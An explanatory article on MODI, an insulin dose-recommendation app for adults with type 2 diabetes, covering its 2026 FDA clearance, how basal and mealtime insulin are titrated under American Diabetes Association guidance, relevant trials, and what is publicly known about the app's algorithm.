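# MODI: the FDA-cleared app that adjusts injected insulin doses in type 2 diabetes

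## What the FDA cleared in September 2026

MODI is a prescription smartphone app, made by the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how to change the doses of insulin they inject. It bases its recommendations on readings from a glucose sensor worn on the skin and on the person's logged injections. On 28 September 2026, DreaMed announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given MODI 510(k) clearance, which is permission to market a device that the agency finds substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The app sends dose changes directly to the patient's phone without a clinician reviewing them first.

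This is the date of the announcement, and the FDA may well have made its decision some days earlier. DreaMed (2026) issued its release that Monday through the Newsfile wire. That evening, The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* reported only that the company had "just received" clearance. For an earlier DreaMed product, the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021) gives 28 September 2021 as the decision date, and the company announced that clearance on 6 October. The FDA cannot have cleared MODI after the announcement, which rules out the October date that some accounts give.

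The FDA cleared MODI for people aged 18 and older with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin at meals, according to *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026). This excludes people with type 1 diabetes, children, people who get their insulin from a pump, and anyone who injects only at meals. In a release of 13 March 2026, DreaMed (2026) had described MODI more broadly, as a product for adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes.

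### Why some people with type 2 diabetes inject insulin

Insulin is a hormone made by the pancreas. It moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat, and limits how much glucose the liver releases between meals. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so the person must take insulin for life.

In early type 2 diabetes, the pancreas still makes insulin, often a lot of it, but muscle, fat and liver respond to it weakly, so the pancreas has to produce more to get the same effect. Over the years, the insulin-making cells often wear down and no longer make enough. Weight loss, exercise and drugs such as metformin can control glucose for a long time, and most people with type 2 diabetes don't take insulin. Doctors prescribe it when other treatments are no longer enough, or immediately if glucose is very high at diagnosis. Some people need it only during a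 serious illness or a course of steroids.

A healthy pancreas releases insulin at a low, steady rate, with a surge whenever the person eats. The two main kinds of injected insulin imitate this pattern. Basal insulin replaces the steady release. It acts slowly, usually for a day or more, and keeps glucose stable between meals and overnight. Mealtime (bolus) insulin replaces the surge. It starts to work within about 15 minutes, is strongest after an hour or two and fades some hours later. People also use it between meals to bring down a high glucose reading.

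Many people with type 2 diabetes inject only basal insulin, once a day, and rely on the insulin their pancreas still makes to cover meals. If their glucose rises too high after eating, the doctor may add mealtime insulin at one meal or at every meal. Injecting both kinds is called multiple daily injections (MDI), and it often means four injections a day.

Software has more to work out when adjusting doses for MDI than for basal insulin alone, because someone on MDI may have four doses to set instead of one, and a mistake in one can look like a mistake in another. For instance, too little insulin at dinner leaves glucose high at bedtime. It may still be high at breakfast, which looks like a shortage of basal insulin. Raising the basal dose would treat the wrong problem and could push glucose too low on a night when dinner was small.

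RTTNews' *Novo Nordisk Wins FDA Nod For Awiqli, First Once-Weekly Basal Insulin* describes a basal insulin that adults with type 2 diabetes inject once a week instead of daily. The day before DreaMed's announcement, Rice (2026) reported in *Weekly insulin is coming to Israel* that the FDA had approved a rival, Eli Lilly's Onswik. Pennic's wording of MODI's cleared use doesn't include any insulin product names, so it is unclear whether MODI can advise on a weekly insulin. I don't assume that it can, because an excessive weekly dose keeps acting for days and a smaller dose the next morning can't make up for it.

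### Measuring glucose

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) has a thin filament that sits just under the skin, usually on the arm or belly, and estimates glucose every few minutes. A CGM that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, compared with two for a person who pricks a finger before breakfast and at bedtime. The CGM user can see the current glucose level, whether it is rising or falling, and all the earlier readings, including any overnight lows that finger pricks would miss.

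CGM readings are estimates of blood glucose. The sensor's filament sits in the fluid between cells, so its readings lag blood glucose by some minutes, and the gap is widest when glucose is changing fast. Lying on the sensor at night can also cause a falsely low reading. Software that sets doses from CGM data has to account for these errors, though they affect a pattern that recurs over many days much less than a single reading.

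HbA1c is the older measure and comes from a blood test. Glucose attaches itself to hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and the higher a person's glucose has been, the larger the share of hemoglobin that carries it. Red cells live for about four months, so the test reflects average glucose over roughly the past three, with the most recent weeks counting most. Doctors convert the percentage into an average glucose level with a standard formula:

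average glucose in mg/dL = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7

An HbA1c of 7%, a common treatment goal for adults, corresponds to an average blood glucose of about 154 mg/dL, and 8% to about 183 mg/dL. Anemia, kidney disease and anything else that changes how long red blood cells live can make the result inaccurate.

Even when HbA1c accurately reflects average glucose, it doesn't show how much glucose varies. One person may stay near 154 mg/dL all day while another swings between 50 and 260, and both can have the same HbA1c. Time in range, the share of CGM readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, helps show this difference. The goal for most adults is above 70%, or about 17 hours a day, with a lower goal for frail or older people. Each percentage point equals about 14 minutes a day, so a five-point rise adds 72 minutes in range.

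Time in range does not distinguish readings that are too high from readings that are too low. Someone with 65% time in range may spend the rest of the day at an undesirable 200 mg/dL, or part of it at a dangerous 50 mg/dL. Clinicians therefore look at low glucose, or hypoglycemia, separately. It begins below 70 mg/dL, where the person should eat or drink something sugary even if they feel well. Below 54 mg/dL, it is clinically significant and may already impair thinking and coordination.

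Severe hypoglycemia is any episode in which the person needs someone else's help to recover, whatever their glucose reading. A CGM cannot detect whether someone needed help, so researchers have to count severe episodes by asking participants or checking their medical records.

### Too much insulin and too little

The brain runs mainly on glucose and stores very little of it. When blood glucose falls, the first signs are usually trembling, sweating, hunger and a pounding heart. If it keeps falling, the person becomes confused, may then have a seizure or lose consciousness, and in rare cases dies. All this can happen within hours of an injection. Injected insulin can't be removed, so the only remedy is to raise blood glucose, either with sugar by mouth while the person can still swallow or with an emergency dose of glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release its stored glucose.

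A small insulin overdose can cause hypoglycemia. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 25 mg/dL, four extra units will lower it by about 100, and someone who goes to bed at 150 may drop to 50 while asleep. With basal insulin, the excess lasts into the next day. Older people are at higher risk, as are people with kidney disease, whose bodies clear insulin more slowly, and people who have had so many lows that they no longer feel the warning signs.

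Too little insulin usually does harm slowly. Glucose of 220 mg/dL may cause thirst and tiredness or no noticeable symptoms, and a week of it seldom causes lasting harm. Years of it damage the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys and the nerves of the feet, and raise the risk of heart attack and stroke. Very high glucose can do harm faster, dehydrating a person with type 2 diabetes to the point of coma over several days, often during an infection. But ordinary dosing errors leave time to notice that a dose is too low and raise it.

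This asymmetry should shape how anyone judges a dosing app, because an overly cautious recommendation leaves glucose high for some weeks, whereas an overly bold one may send someone to hospital the same night. It also helps explain why clinicians and patients hesitate to raise doses, and why so many people stay for years on doses that are too small.

### What the app does, and what the patient still does

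MODI uses the CGM curve and logged injections to calculate a specific change in insulin dose, in units, and shows it on the phone. The Jerusalem Post reported that no physician has to configure the initial settings or approve each adjustment. A clinician must prescribe the app, but after that, dose changes can reach the patient between appointments without any action by the clinic.

MODI recommends a dose, but the patient decides whether to follow it, sets the pen and injects. "Autonomous dosing advice" is a fair name for this arrangement if "autonomous" refers only to the advice, which needs no clinician's approval. The app relies on the patient for everything else, including an honest log. If someone injects 20 units and records nothing, the app has incorrect information about what produced that night's glucose.

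Headlines make such advice easy to confuse with automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts the flow of insulin by itself using CGM readings. The FDA used the phrase "automated insulin dosing" when it extended the pump maker Insulet's SmartAdjust software to adults with type 2 diabetes. DreaMed's headline for MODI has the similar phrase "Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations", but with a recommendation the patient still decides whether to inject the dose. An automated pump can cut back insulin within minutes when glucose starts to fall, while an app for people who inject can only change the next dose. However, a person who reads a recommendation can reject one that looks absurd, though it is unclear how often patients would.

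DreaMed also presents MODI as the first FDA-cleared product of its kind. Software that recommends insulin doses to patients is older, as AJMC's *FDA clears phone app for dnav insulin guidance service* shows, so the claim depends on MODI's use of CGM data across both basal-only treatment and MDI.

### How many people it could concern

The company says that 85% of insulin users in the United States inject rather than use a pump, and that more than eight million people there inject insulin daily. Both figures cover everyone who injects, including children and people with type 1 diabetes, which is a broader group than the one for which the FDA cleared MODI.

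A closer estimate, from Insulet via MedTech Dive, is that roughly six million Americans with type 2 diabetes take insulin and about 2.5 million of them are on MDI. Most of the remaining 3.5 million presumably inject basal insulin alone. Insulet sells pumps to this market and also has reason to make it look large, so its estimate is not an independent check.

The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. If eight million people are 85% of all insulin users, there are about 9.4 million users in total. Subtracting Insulet's six million leaves 3.4 million, nearly all of whom would have to have type 1 diabetes, well above the usual estimates of around two million Americans. DreaMed's eight million may be closer to the number of all insulin users, or Insulet's six million may be too low. Either way, six million is a more sensible ceiling for MODI than eight. Fewer still could use it today,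 because a user needs a prescription, a CGM and a suitable phone.

### DreaMed and the name MODI

DreaMed, based in Petah Tikva near Tel Aviv, grew out of research at Schneider Children's Medical Center, a hospital owned by the Israeli health organization Clalit. Pennic reports that the company spun off in 2014 and has received more than $35.5 million in funding, with $23 million from research grants and $12.5 million from equity investors, including the pump maker Medtronic. Co-founder Eran Atlas is DreaMed's chief executive.

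Until MODI, the company mainly made software for clinics. Its Advisor Pro program suggested changes in insulin treatment to health professionals, and the 2021 clearance extended it from type 1 to type 2 diabetes. The FDA (2023) cleared a later platform, endo.digital, in a letter of 3 October 2023. Patients could see the results in a companion app, but only after a clinician had signed off, a step that MODI removes. The app's entry in the US government's public device database, AccessGUDID's *Diary Mobile App*, states that the healthcare provider approves the insulin plan, possibly with help from the endo.digital algorithm.

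The company justifies doing so by pointing to a shortage of specialists. DreaMed has said that the United States has one endocrinologist for every 6,000 people with diagnosed diabetes, and Atlas argued in March that most insulin users get their care from primary care teams without ready access to a specialist. A tool that still needs an expert's approval for each change does little for a clinic without an expert. The shortage is a reasonable argument for wanting such an app, but it isn't evidence that the doses are right.

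MODI is named in memory of Modi (Mordechai) Amir, a 67-year-old technology enthusiast from Kibbutz Kfar Aza who died in the attacks of 7 October 2023. DreaMed met his family through Next October, an initiative that pairs Israeli startups with people who died in the attacks and the fighting that day. The company registered the app under his name with the family's blessing.

In March 2026 DreaMed described MODI as an investigational device that was not for sale. The clearance allows DreaMed to sell it in the United States, but The Jerusalem Post's report on the clearance gives no launch date or price, and it is unclear whether patients can get the app yet.

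## How insulin doses are adjusted without an app

Clinicians start people with type 2 diabetes on a small dose of basal insulin and then titrate it, changing the dose step by step until glucose reaches its target. The American Diabetes Association describes the procedure in its Standards of Care, which most US clinics follow and which the Association revises every year. As of 5 December 2026, the newest edition is the 2026 one, which came out in December 2025 (American College of Physicians, 2025), so the 2027 edition may come out within weeks.

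The doses in this section may not change much in the 2027 edition. The starting dose, the size of each increase and the reduction after low blood sugar are the same in the American Diabetes Association's 2025 and 2026 charts for injected treatment. The Association's *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024) contains the 2025 chart, and *Standards of Care in Diabetes* (2026), a slide set from the insulin maker Novo Nordisk, reproduces the 2026 chart.

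### The starting dose

Insulin is no longer the first injection for most people with type 2 diabetes, and the Association advises trying a GLP-1 drug such as semaglutide, or the related drug tirzepatide, before it. These drugs prompt the pancreas to release more insulin when glucose is high, and they reduce appetite. They also need little titration, according to *The Modern Role of Basal Insulin in Advancing Therapy* (2025), a review in *Diabetes Care*. Insulin should come first if HbA1c is above 10%, if glucose is 300 mg/dL or more, if high glucose is causing symptoms, or if the person may have type 1 diabetes.

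In October 2026 the Association and its European counterpart published a new joint consensus. According to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, it gives metformin's former place early in treatment to GLP-1 drugs and to SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. Someone who starts insulin today is therefore likely to be taking several other drugs, and a change in any of them can change how much insulin the person needs. The main worry is sulfonylureas, older tablets that make the pancreas release insulin whether or not glucose is high. According to the drug reference Epocrates, the Association advises reconsidering them when insulin starts, because the combination makes low blood glucose more likely.

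The usual starting dose is 10 units a day, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kilogram of body weight, which is 9 to 18 units for someone who weighs 90 kg. These doses are deliberately low because body weight is a poor guide to how much insulin a person will eventually need, which may be 20 units or well over 100. The only way to find out is to raise the dose and watch the effect.

### Raising it, and cutting it after a low

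The Association's example of a titration rule is to add 2 units every three days until fasting glucose reaches its goal without hypoglycemia. The Association also allows other evidence-based rules. In *Type 2 Diabetes*, a review for family doctors, Marrison, Bragg and Tran (2026) likewise put the fastest reasonable pace at one change every two or three days. A new dose of daily basal insulin takes about that long to have its full effect, so anyone who raises it sooner is responding to glucose readings that still reflect the old dose.

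Fasting glucose, measured on waking, guides the dose because the person hasn't eaten for hours and the reading mostly reflects the effect of basal insulin. The clinician chooses the goal. For most adults, the Association's range before meals is 80 to 130 mg/dL, according to Bennett's *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, a newsletter from Montana's health department on the 2026 edition.

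People who wear a CGM have goals for low glucose too. Most adults should spend less than 4% of the day (just under an hour) below 70 mg/dL, and less than 1% below 54. For older people with several illnesses, the Association lowers the limit for time below 70 to 1%, or about 14 minutes a day, and accepts a time in range of 50%. A clinician would normally aim for a higher fasting glucose in these patients as well.

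After an episode of low blood sugar, clinicians first look for a cause. If the patient skipped dinner or injected twice by mistake, the dose itself may be fine. If there is no clear reason, the American Diabetes Association advises cutting the dose by 10% to 20%. If the reading was below 54 mg/dL or the patient needed someone else's help, the Association's 2025 *Abridged Standards of Care* for primary care also advises clinicians to review the whole treatment promptly and consider switching drugs. It recommends prescribing glucagon to everyone who takes insulin.

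### An invented patient

A hypothetical patient weighs 90 kg and starts on 10 units of basal insulin. Her fasting glucose on that dose is 180 mg/dL. She needs 40 units to bring it down to 120, but neither she nor her doctor knows that yet. The table shows how long she takes to reach 40 units on four schedules. All the figures are illustrative and assume that nothing interrupts the increases.

| Schedule | Increases needed | Time to reach 40 units |
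|---|---|---|
| 2 units every three days | 15 | 45 days |
| 2 units every week | 15 | 15 weeks |
| 4 units every month | 8 | 8 months |
| 4 units at each quarterly visit | 8 | 2 years |

Three months after starting, the patient on the first schedule has been at her target for six weeks. On the last schedule, her fasting glucose is 180 at that point, and the clinic is about to raise her dose from 10 units to 14.

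A doctor who won't see a patient again for three months has good reason not to add 10 units at once, since a mistake could go unnoticed until the patient has a serious low. But this caution means each visit raises the dose only slightly, and one low can undo the increases from several visits. If the patient has an unexplained low at 40 units, the recommended cut is 4 to 8 units. If she turns out to still need 40, getting back there would take 6 to 12 days at 2 units every three days, but three to six months at 4 units a quarter.

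A fixed step also becomes a smaller percentage increase as the dose grows. Two units is a 20% increase for someone on 10 units and a 5% increase for someone on 40. A person who needs 100 units would take four and a half months to reach that dose, even without any pauses.

### When basal insulin is already too high

Fasting glucose can reach its goal while HbA1c stays high because glucose rises after meals. Raising the basal insulin dose is then the wrong treatment, a mistake clinicians call overbasalization.

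The Association's signs that the basal dose may be too high include a large fall in glucose between bedtime and morning, or between the peak after one meal and the start of the next. Others are lows, including those without symptoms, and wide swings in glucose. Suppose a patient goes to bed at 210 mg/dL and wakes at 120. Her morning reading looks good, but only because basal insulin lowered the glucose that was still high after dinner. If she ate little one evening and went to bed at 130, the same fall of 90 would take her to 40.

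Epocrates' version of the advice also treats a basal dose above about 0.5 units per kilogram a day as a warning sign. Pharmacy Times' *Improving Glycemic Control in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* puts the point of diminishing returns at 0.5 to 0.8 units per kilogram. For a 90 kg person that is 45 to 72 units, so the invented patient, at 40 units, is just below that range. A dose above the limit is a reason to check the glucose pattern, though some people with strong insulin resistance do need more.

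Clinics often raise basal insulin past 0.5 units per kilogram. Kevin Cowart and colleagues found that about 40% of patients at a Florida primary care clinic between 2015 and 2018 had an HbA1c above 8% despite taking more than that dose, as The Hospitalist reported. That share presumably refers to patients on basal insulin, since most people with type 2 diabetes take none. The data come from one clinic and predate the wide use of GLP-1 drugs. Still, many of these patients had received plenty of dose increases but had not been changed to a treatment that acts on the rise in blood sugar after meals, which complicates the common view that doctors are too timid to raise doses.

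### Adding mealtime insulin

For someone who isn't yet taking a GLP-1 drug, the Association suggests trying one before adding mealtime insulin, since it also lowers glucose after eating. If HbA1c remains too high, the patient starts with one mealtime injection a day, at the largest meal or the one that raises glucose most. The first dose is 4 units, or 10% of the basal dose. If HbA1c is below 8%, the clinician should consider lowering the basal dose by the same amount to avoid low glucose.

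Both rules give the same answer for the invented patient. She injects 4 units at dinner and, if her HbA1c is 7.8%, may lower her basal insulin from 40 to 36 units. She then raises the dinner dose by 1 to 2 units, or 10% to 15%, twice a week. After an unexplained low, she cuts the responsible dose by 10% to 20%. If one mealtime injection isn't enough, she adds one at a second meal and then at a third, which brings her to full MDI. Some people instead use premixed insulin, which requires fewer injections, but its proportions are fixed, so they can't adjust one component without the other.

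Adjusting doses gets harder with each added injection. A patient on basal insulin alone has one dose to review every three days. Adding three mealtime doses, each reviewed twice a week, brings the total to about eight decisions a week, and each decision depends on working out which dose caused which reading. Few clinics could do this for one patient, let alone for all their patients.

### Why doses stay too low

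The Association gives a dose increase every three days as an example, and it tells clinicians to reassess treatment every three to six months to avoid what it calls therapeutic inertia. On that schedule, the dose could be raised about 30 times between visits three months apart, but only if someone makes the changes between appointments.

A nurse or pharmacist can adjust the dose by phone. But if each call takes ten minutes, the hypothetical patient's 15 increases take two and a half hours, and a clinic with 100 such patients needs 250 hours. At a diabetes technology conference in Barcelona in March, Heman Shakeri of the University of Virginia attributed the delay partly to clinicians' lack of time and patients' fear of hypoglycemia, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026). Someone who has woken at 3 a.m. sweating and confused may prefer a fasting glucose of 180,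 and may inject less than prescribed without telling the doctor. Marrison and colleagues also list weight gain and the complexity of the treatment as difficulties.

Missed doses look just like a dose that is too small. If the invented patient is prescribed 40 units a day but skips two days in seven, she averages about 29. Her fasting glucose is high, so her doctor, who doesn't know about the skipped days, raises the dose to 50. If she then goes on holiday with a partner who reminds her every evening, she takes 50 units a day, 10 more than she needs. Before raising a dose, a doctor should therefore first ask whether the patient is taking the current one.

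### How long it takes, and how many miss their targets

Shakeri estimated that reaching an effective basal dose can take about 16 weeks even when clinicians follow the recommended protocol, and that many people never reach one. This is a speaker's estimate, not a measurement of ordinary care, but 16 weeks is plausible. The invented patient would take 15 weeks at 2 units a week, and real patients have episodes of low blood sugar, illnesses and holidays that interrupt the increases.

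Shakeri also presented a small randomized trial, in 16 adults with type 2 diabetes already on basal insulin, that hints at how much the delay worsens glucose control. Some participants briefly wore an automated pump set to adjust only their basal insulin. Their time in range rose by about 20 percentage points, to 67%, with no increase in time spent low, and the results held when they went back to injections at the dose the pump had found. Their earlier doses had evidently been too small. The comparison group, whose basal dose was titrated from CGM data, did about as well once both groups were injecting. This suggests that frequent adjustment mattered more than the pump, though the trial was too small to be conclusive.

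A larger British trial, FreeDM2, gives a better idea of how well people on basal insulin control their glucose. Emma Wilmot of the University of Nottingham presented it at the same conference. It enrolled 303 adults who took basal insulin together with an SGLT2 inhibitor or a GLP-1-type drug and had had diabetes for 17 years on average. Despite these modern drugs, their mean HbA1c at the start was 8.8% and their time in range was 40%, far from the usual goals of below 7% and above 70%. Trials like this tend to recruit people whose glucose is high, so the averages don't describe everyone on basal insulin.

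The researchers randomly assigned two thirds of the participants to a CGM and the rest to finger pricks. For the first 16 weeks, participants could adjust their own insulin. For the next 16 weeks, those still above target could get a clinician's help to add other drugs.

| | CGM | Finger pricks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean HbA1c at four months | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean HbA1c at eight months | 7.8% | 8.3% |
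| Time in range at eight months | 60% | 50% |
| HbA1c below 8% at eight months | 62% | 48% |

After eight months in a trial, 38% of the continuous glucose monitor (CGM) group and 52% of the finger-prick group still had not got their HbA1c below 8%, a looser goal than most adults have.

Insulin doses didn't differ significantly at four or eight months between people with a CGM and people who pricked a finger twice a day, even though the CGM group could see every high morning reading and were free to act on it. Their glucose improved anyway, perhaps because they ate better and moved more in the first months. So a sensor doesn't by itself get doses raised. A tool that turns the readings into a specific dose might help, but this result doesn't show that the tool has to be software.

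### Patients who follow a written rule

The cheap alternative is a sheet of paper. The Association recommended that patients titrate their own insulin as early as its 2018 edition, in steps of 2 to 4 units once or twice a week. A rule for the invented patient, put together here from the Association's current numbers as an illustration, could look like this:

- Measure your glucose every morning before you eat.
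- Every three days, look at the last three readings. If all of them are above 130, inject 2 more units a day from now on.
- If any reading is 130 or lower, but none is below 70, keep the same dose.
- If any reading is below 70, inject 10% less and call the clinic.
- When you reach 45 units, stop increasing and call the clinic.

With this sheet and a glucose meter, she could reach 40 units in 45 days without an appointment. The last line is meant to catch overbasalization, since 45 units is 0.5 units per kilogram at her weight.

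Castellana, Procino and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy and safety of patient-led versus physician-led titration of basal insulin*, pooled six randomized trials that compared the two approaches in people with uncontrolled type 2 diabetes, with at least 12 weeks of follow-up. Patients who adjusted their own dose had lower HbA1c and lower fasting glucose than those whose doctors adjusted it. They also had a slightly higher risk of hypoglycemia and weighed slightly more, according to the American College of Physicians' *Patient-led titration of basal insulin appears effective in type 2 diabetes* (2020). One would expect this pattern if the patients simply took more insulin. According to the summary, patient-led titration appeared noninferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin that researchers consider acceptable.

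That is good evidence by the standards of this field, because the trials were randomized and compared the written rule with dose adjustment by doctors. Doctors in a trial probably follow up more closely than doctors in a busy practice, so a written rule might beat ordinary care by more than it beat the trial doctors. But people who volunteer for such a trial are likely to be more willing than average to raise their own dose, and they get training. A patient who is afraid of low blood sugar, has poor eyesight or finds the arithmetic hard may not use the written instructions. It is less clear how best to help such patients. In *How can we best support insulin self-titration in type 2 diabetes patients*, a Thai pharmacy thesis comparing kinds of support, Pitak (2024) describes the evidence on the best strategies as limited.

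The sheet also relies on one reading a day, so it misses overnight lows and steep falls from a high bedtime reading. It doesn't distinguish a missed injection from a dose that is too small. The six trials tested it only for basal insulin. A written rule for four doses would need separate instructions for each meal and some way to decide which dose to change first, and many patients would struggle to follow it.

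For people who take only basal insulin, an app such as MODI therefore has to do better than a free paper sheet of dosing instructions, which worked about as well as dose adjustment by doctors in randomized trials. For people on multiple daily injections (MDI), paper instructions work much less well and an app can help more, but its mistakes are also harder for the patient to spot.

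## How MODI works out a new dose

MODI repeatedly takes in glucose readings and shows a new dose on the patient's phone. Public documents describe most of this cycle but not how MODI calculates the dose. The most detailed account of MODI in use is the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry for its current trial, MODIUS, titled *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*. More is known about DreaMed's earlier software for clinics, Advisor Pro and its successor endo.digital, because the FDA published summaries of its reviews. DreaMed says MODI builds on that work, so the older documents are a reasonable guide to how MODI may work, but they can't confirm any detail of it.

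### From the sensor to the phone

Participants in MODIUS wear Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3, a CGM that sends its readings to the phone automatically. They enter their injections, meals and daily activities themselves in DreaMed's Diary app. The Diary is older than MODI, and patients of clinics that use endo.digital log their insulin, food and exercise in it, according to AccessGUDID. A person who eats three meals and injects four times a day has up to seven meals and injections to log each day, or 98 in two weeks.

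The phone must upload the data at least once a day, which suggests the calculation runs on DreaMed's servers. DreaMed's endo.digital has a separately numbered "Algorithm Server", according to a 2023 company filing republished by the consultancy Innolitics. Drug Discovery News also described Advisor Pro as cloud-based. If MODI works the same way, a phone without a connection can show the last plan but can't get a new one.

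The algorithm then analyzes the readings and the log and produces a plan, a set of daily doses to use until the next plan arrives. For someone on basal insulin alone, the plan may be a single number, such as 22 units every evening. For someone on MDI, it also has to include doses for meals. No clinician reviews the plan, so only the patient can stop a bad dose.

The log is the least reliable part of this process, and DreaMed appears to be looking for ways to rely on it less. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prospective Evaluation of a Dose Guidance System for People With Diabetes* describes a randomized trial, run by Clalit, in people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The software receives only the time of each injection in one group, and both the time and the amount in the other. Decentrialz's entry for the trial lists DreaMed as a collaborator. The trial's title mentions only a "dose guidance system",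 so the device may or may not be MODI.

If the time of each injection turns out to be enough without the dose, a cap that clips onto the insulin pen could record it automatically, so the patient wouldn't have to type anything. But the software would then have to assume that the patient injected the recommended amount. If someone dialed 30 units instead of the recommended 20 and their blood sugar fell too low, the cause wouldn't appear in the data.

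### Which insulins and doses the trial allows

MODIUS allows only the insulins named in MODI's instructions for use. Participants on insulin take one basal injection a day. People can't join if they have used premixed insulin or NPH, an older intermediate-acting insulin, in the past three months, or if they take more than 128 units of basal insulin a day or more than 79 units in a single mealtime injection.

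These are conditions for entering a trial, and the software's own limits may differ. The ceilings may reflect the capacity of insulin pens, many of which deliver at most 80 units at a time and some up to 160. A dose above the pen's maximum requires two injections, which complicates the advice and the log.

The trial also admits people with type 2 diabetes who haven't used insulin for three months and now need to start basal insulin. Their first dose has to be chosen, whereas the current dose is the natural starting point for someone already on insulin. The Jerusalem Post reports that no physician configures the initial settings, which suggests that MODI can choose the first dose, but the protocol doesn't make clear whether the app or the trial doctor does.

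### Mealtime doses by the clock or by the size of the meal

Participants on MDI agree to use one of two schemes for mealtime insulin. In the first, the dose depends on the time of day. For example, a participant might take 6 units at breakfast, 8 at lunch and 10 at dinner, regardless of what they eat. In the second, the dose depends on the size of the meal. A participant might take 5 units for a small meal, 8 for a normal one and 12 for a large one, at any time of day.

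Neither scheme requires the patient to count grams of carbohydrate, which many people find tedious and often get wrong. Dosing by time of day is simpler and suits someone who eats similar meals each day. It works badly for someone who has soup for dinner on Monday and pizza on Tuesday, because a dose that covers the pizza is too much for the soup. Dosing by meal size avoids this problem if the patient's idea of a "large" meal stays consistent. However, it doesn't adjust for time of day, and many people need more insulin at breakfast than they do for the same food later on.

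The two schemes also give the algorithm different amounts of data for each dose. Over two weeks, dosing by time of day divides 42 main meals into 14 breakfasts, 14 lunches and 14 dinners. Dosing by meal size might divide the same 42 into 30 normal meals, eight small ones and four large ones. Four meals are little evidence for changing a dose, and the dose for large meals is the biggest of the three.

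Endo.digital has two options, Fixed Meal and Meal Estimation, which are probably the same schemes under other names. Both come with a sliding scale, a table of extra units to add when glucose is high before the meal. It might add 1 unit above 180 mg/dL and 2 units above 220. The MODIUS protocol doesn't mention a sliding scale. Without one, a patient would inject the same dose before dinner whether their glucose was 110 or 250 mg/dL.

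### The separate bolus calculator

The Diary app can also contain a bolus calculator, which works out a single mealtime dose from what the patient is about to eat and the current glucose. DreaMed's exact formula isn't public, but calculators of this kind usually start from:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how much one unit lowers glucose. Suppose a person with a glucose of 200 mg/dL and a target of 120 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With a ratio of 10 and a correction factor of 40, they need 6 units for the meal and 2 for the correction, for a total of 8.

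The calculator applies the person's settings to one meal, while the dose-adjustment algorithm uses data from many days to propose new settings. If a ratio is wrong, every dose the calculator gives will be wrong in the same direction until someone changes the ratio.

The FDA cleared the calculator in 2021 as part of the Advisor Pro platform, for people who inject rapid-acting insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a healthcare provider must set it up. That requirement is a poor match for MODI, which needs no clinician to configure it, and the two schemes in MODIUS make a carbohydrate calculator unnecessary. It is unclear whether people who use MODI can also have the calculator.

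### How often the dose changes

Pennic reports that MODI "continuously translates" sensor curves and logged injections into dose adjustments. "Continuously" probably describes the stream of data, or advice that keeps coming between appointments. It can't mean that the dose itself changes continuously, because a new basal dose needs two or three days to take full effect.

DreaMed's studies used much longer intervals. Nimri, Weizman Demri and colleagues (2026) sent recommendations to patients' phones every two weeks for 12 weeks (*Decision Support Tool for Self-Management of Insulin Dosing in Type 1 Diabetes*). In an earlier trial of Advisor Pro's algorithm for injections, participants followed each plan for two and a half weeks, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Decision Support System for People With Diabetes*. A study physician had to approve the plans in the first part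 of that trial, but participants received them directly in the second part.

Other developers' algorithms have given advice more often than MODI. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a 16-week trial in which an algorithm for type 2 diabetes gave 30 participants weekly advice.

The MODIUS protocol requires a daily upload but doesn't give an interval between dose changes. Two weeks is the best guess based on DreaMed's earlier studies, though both the type 1 study and the older trial may be poor guides to an app for type 2 diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes are more prone to low blood sugar, which is a reason to change doses slowly, while basal insulin in type 2 diabetes can safely be increased every few days.

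The time between dose changes matters as much as their size. The hypothetical patient from the previous section starts on 10 units of basal insulin and needs 40. The table shows how long she would take to reach 40 units with steps of 2 units and with steps of about 20%, which grow from 2 units to 6. This again assumes that nothing interrupts the increases.

| Time between changes | Steps of 2 units | Steps of about 20% |
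|---|---|---|
| Three days | 45 days | 24 days |
| One week | 15 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Two weeks | 30 weeks | 16 weeks |

An app that added 2 units every two weeks would take 30 weeks to raise the dose as much as the paper instructions do in 45 days. To keep pace at that interval, it would have to raise the dose in steps too large to be safe. So if MODI works on a two-week cycle, it can't be much faster than a conscientious patient with a glucose meter, and its advantages would have to be in other areas, such as handling mealtime doses or catching overnight lows. A doctor thinking of prescribing it should ask DreaMed how often the app changes the dose and by how much.

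### What is public about the algorithm

| | MODI | DreaMed's older software for injections |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose data | CGM | CGM, finger pricks or both |
| Period of data it needs | Not public | 21 days |
| Minimum amount of data | Not public | Three finger pricks a day if there is no CGM; the CGM minimum is not public |
| Mealtime plans | By time of day or by meal size | The same kinds, plus carbohydrate counting |
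| Largest single change | Not public | Not public |
| Response to a low | Not public | Not public |

The FDA has more information than this. Its rules for the older software require the maker to describe how the software generates recommendations, how much data it needs and how it keeps dosing errors within safe limits. The agency doesn't publish most of that description. The 2018 summary for the first Advisor Pro, reproduced in Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, has the code for a trade-secret redaction right after the list of outputs.

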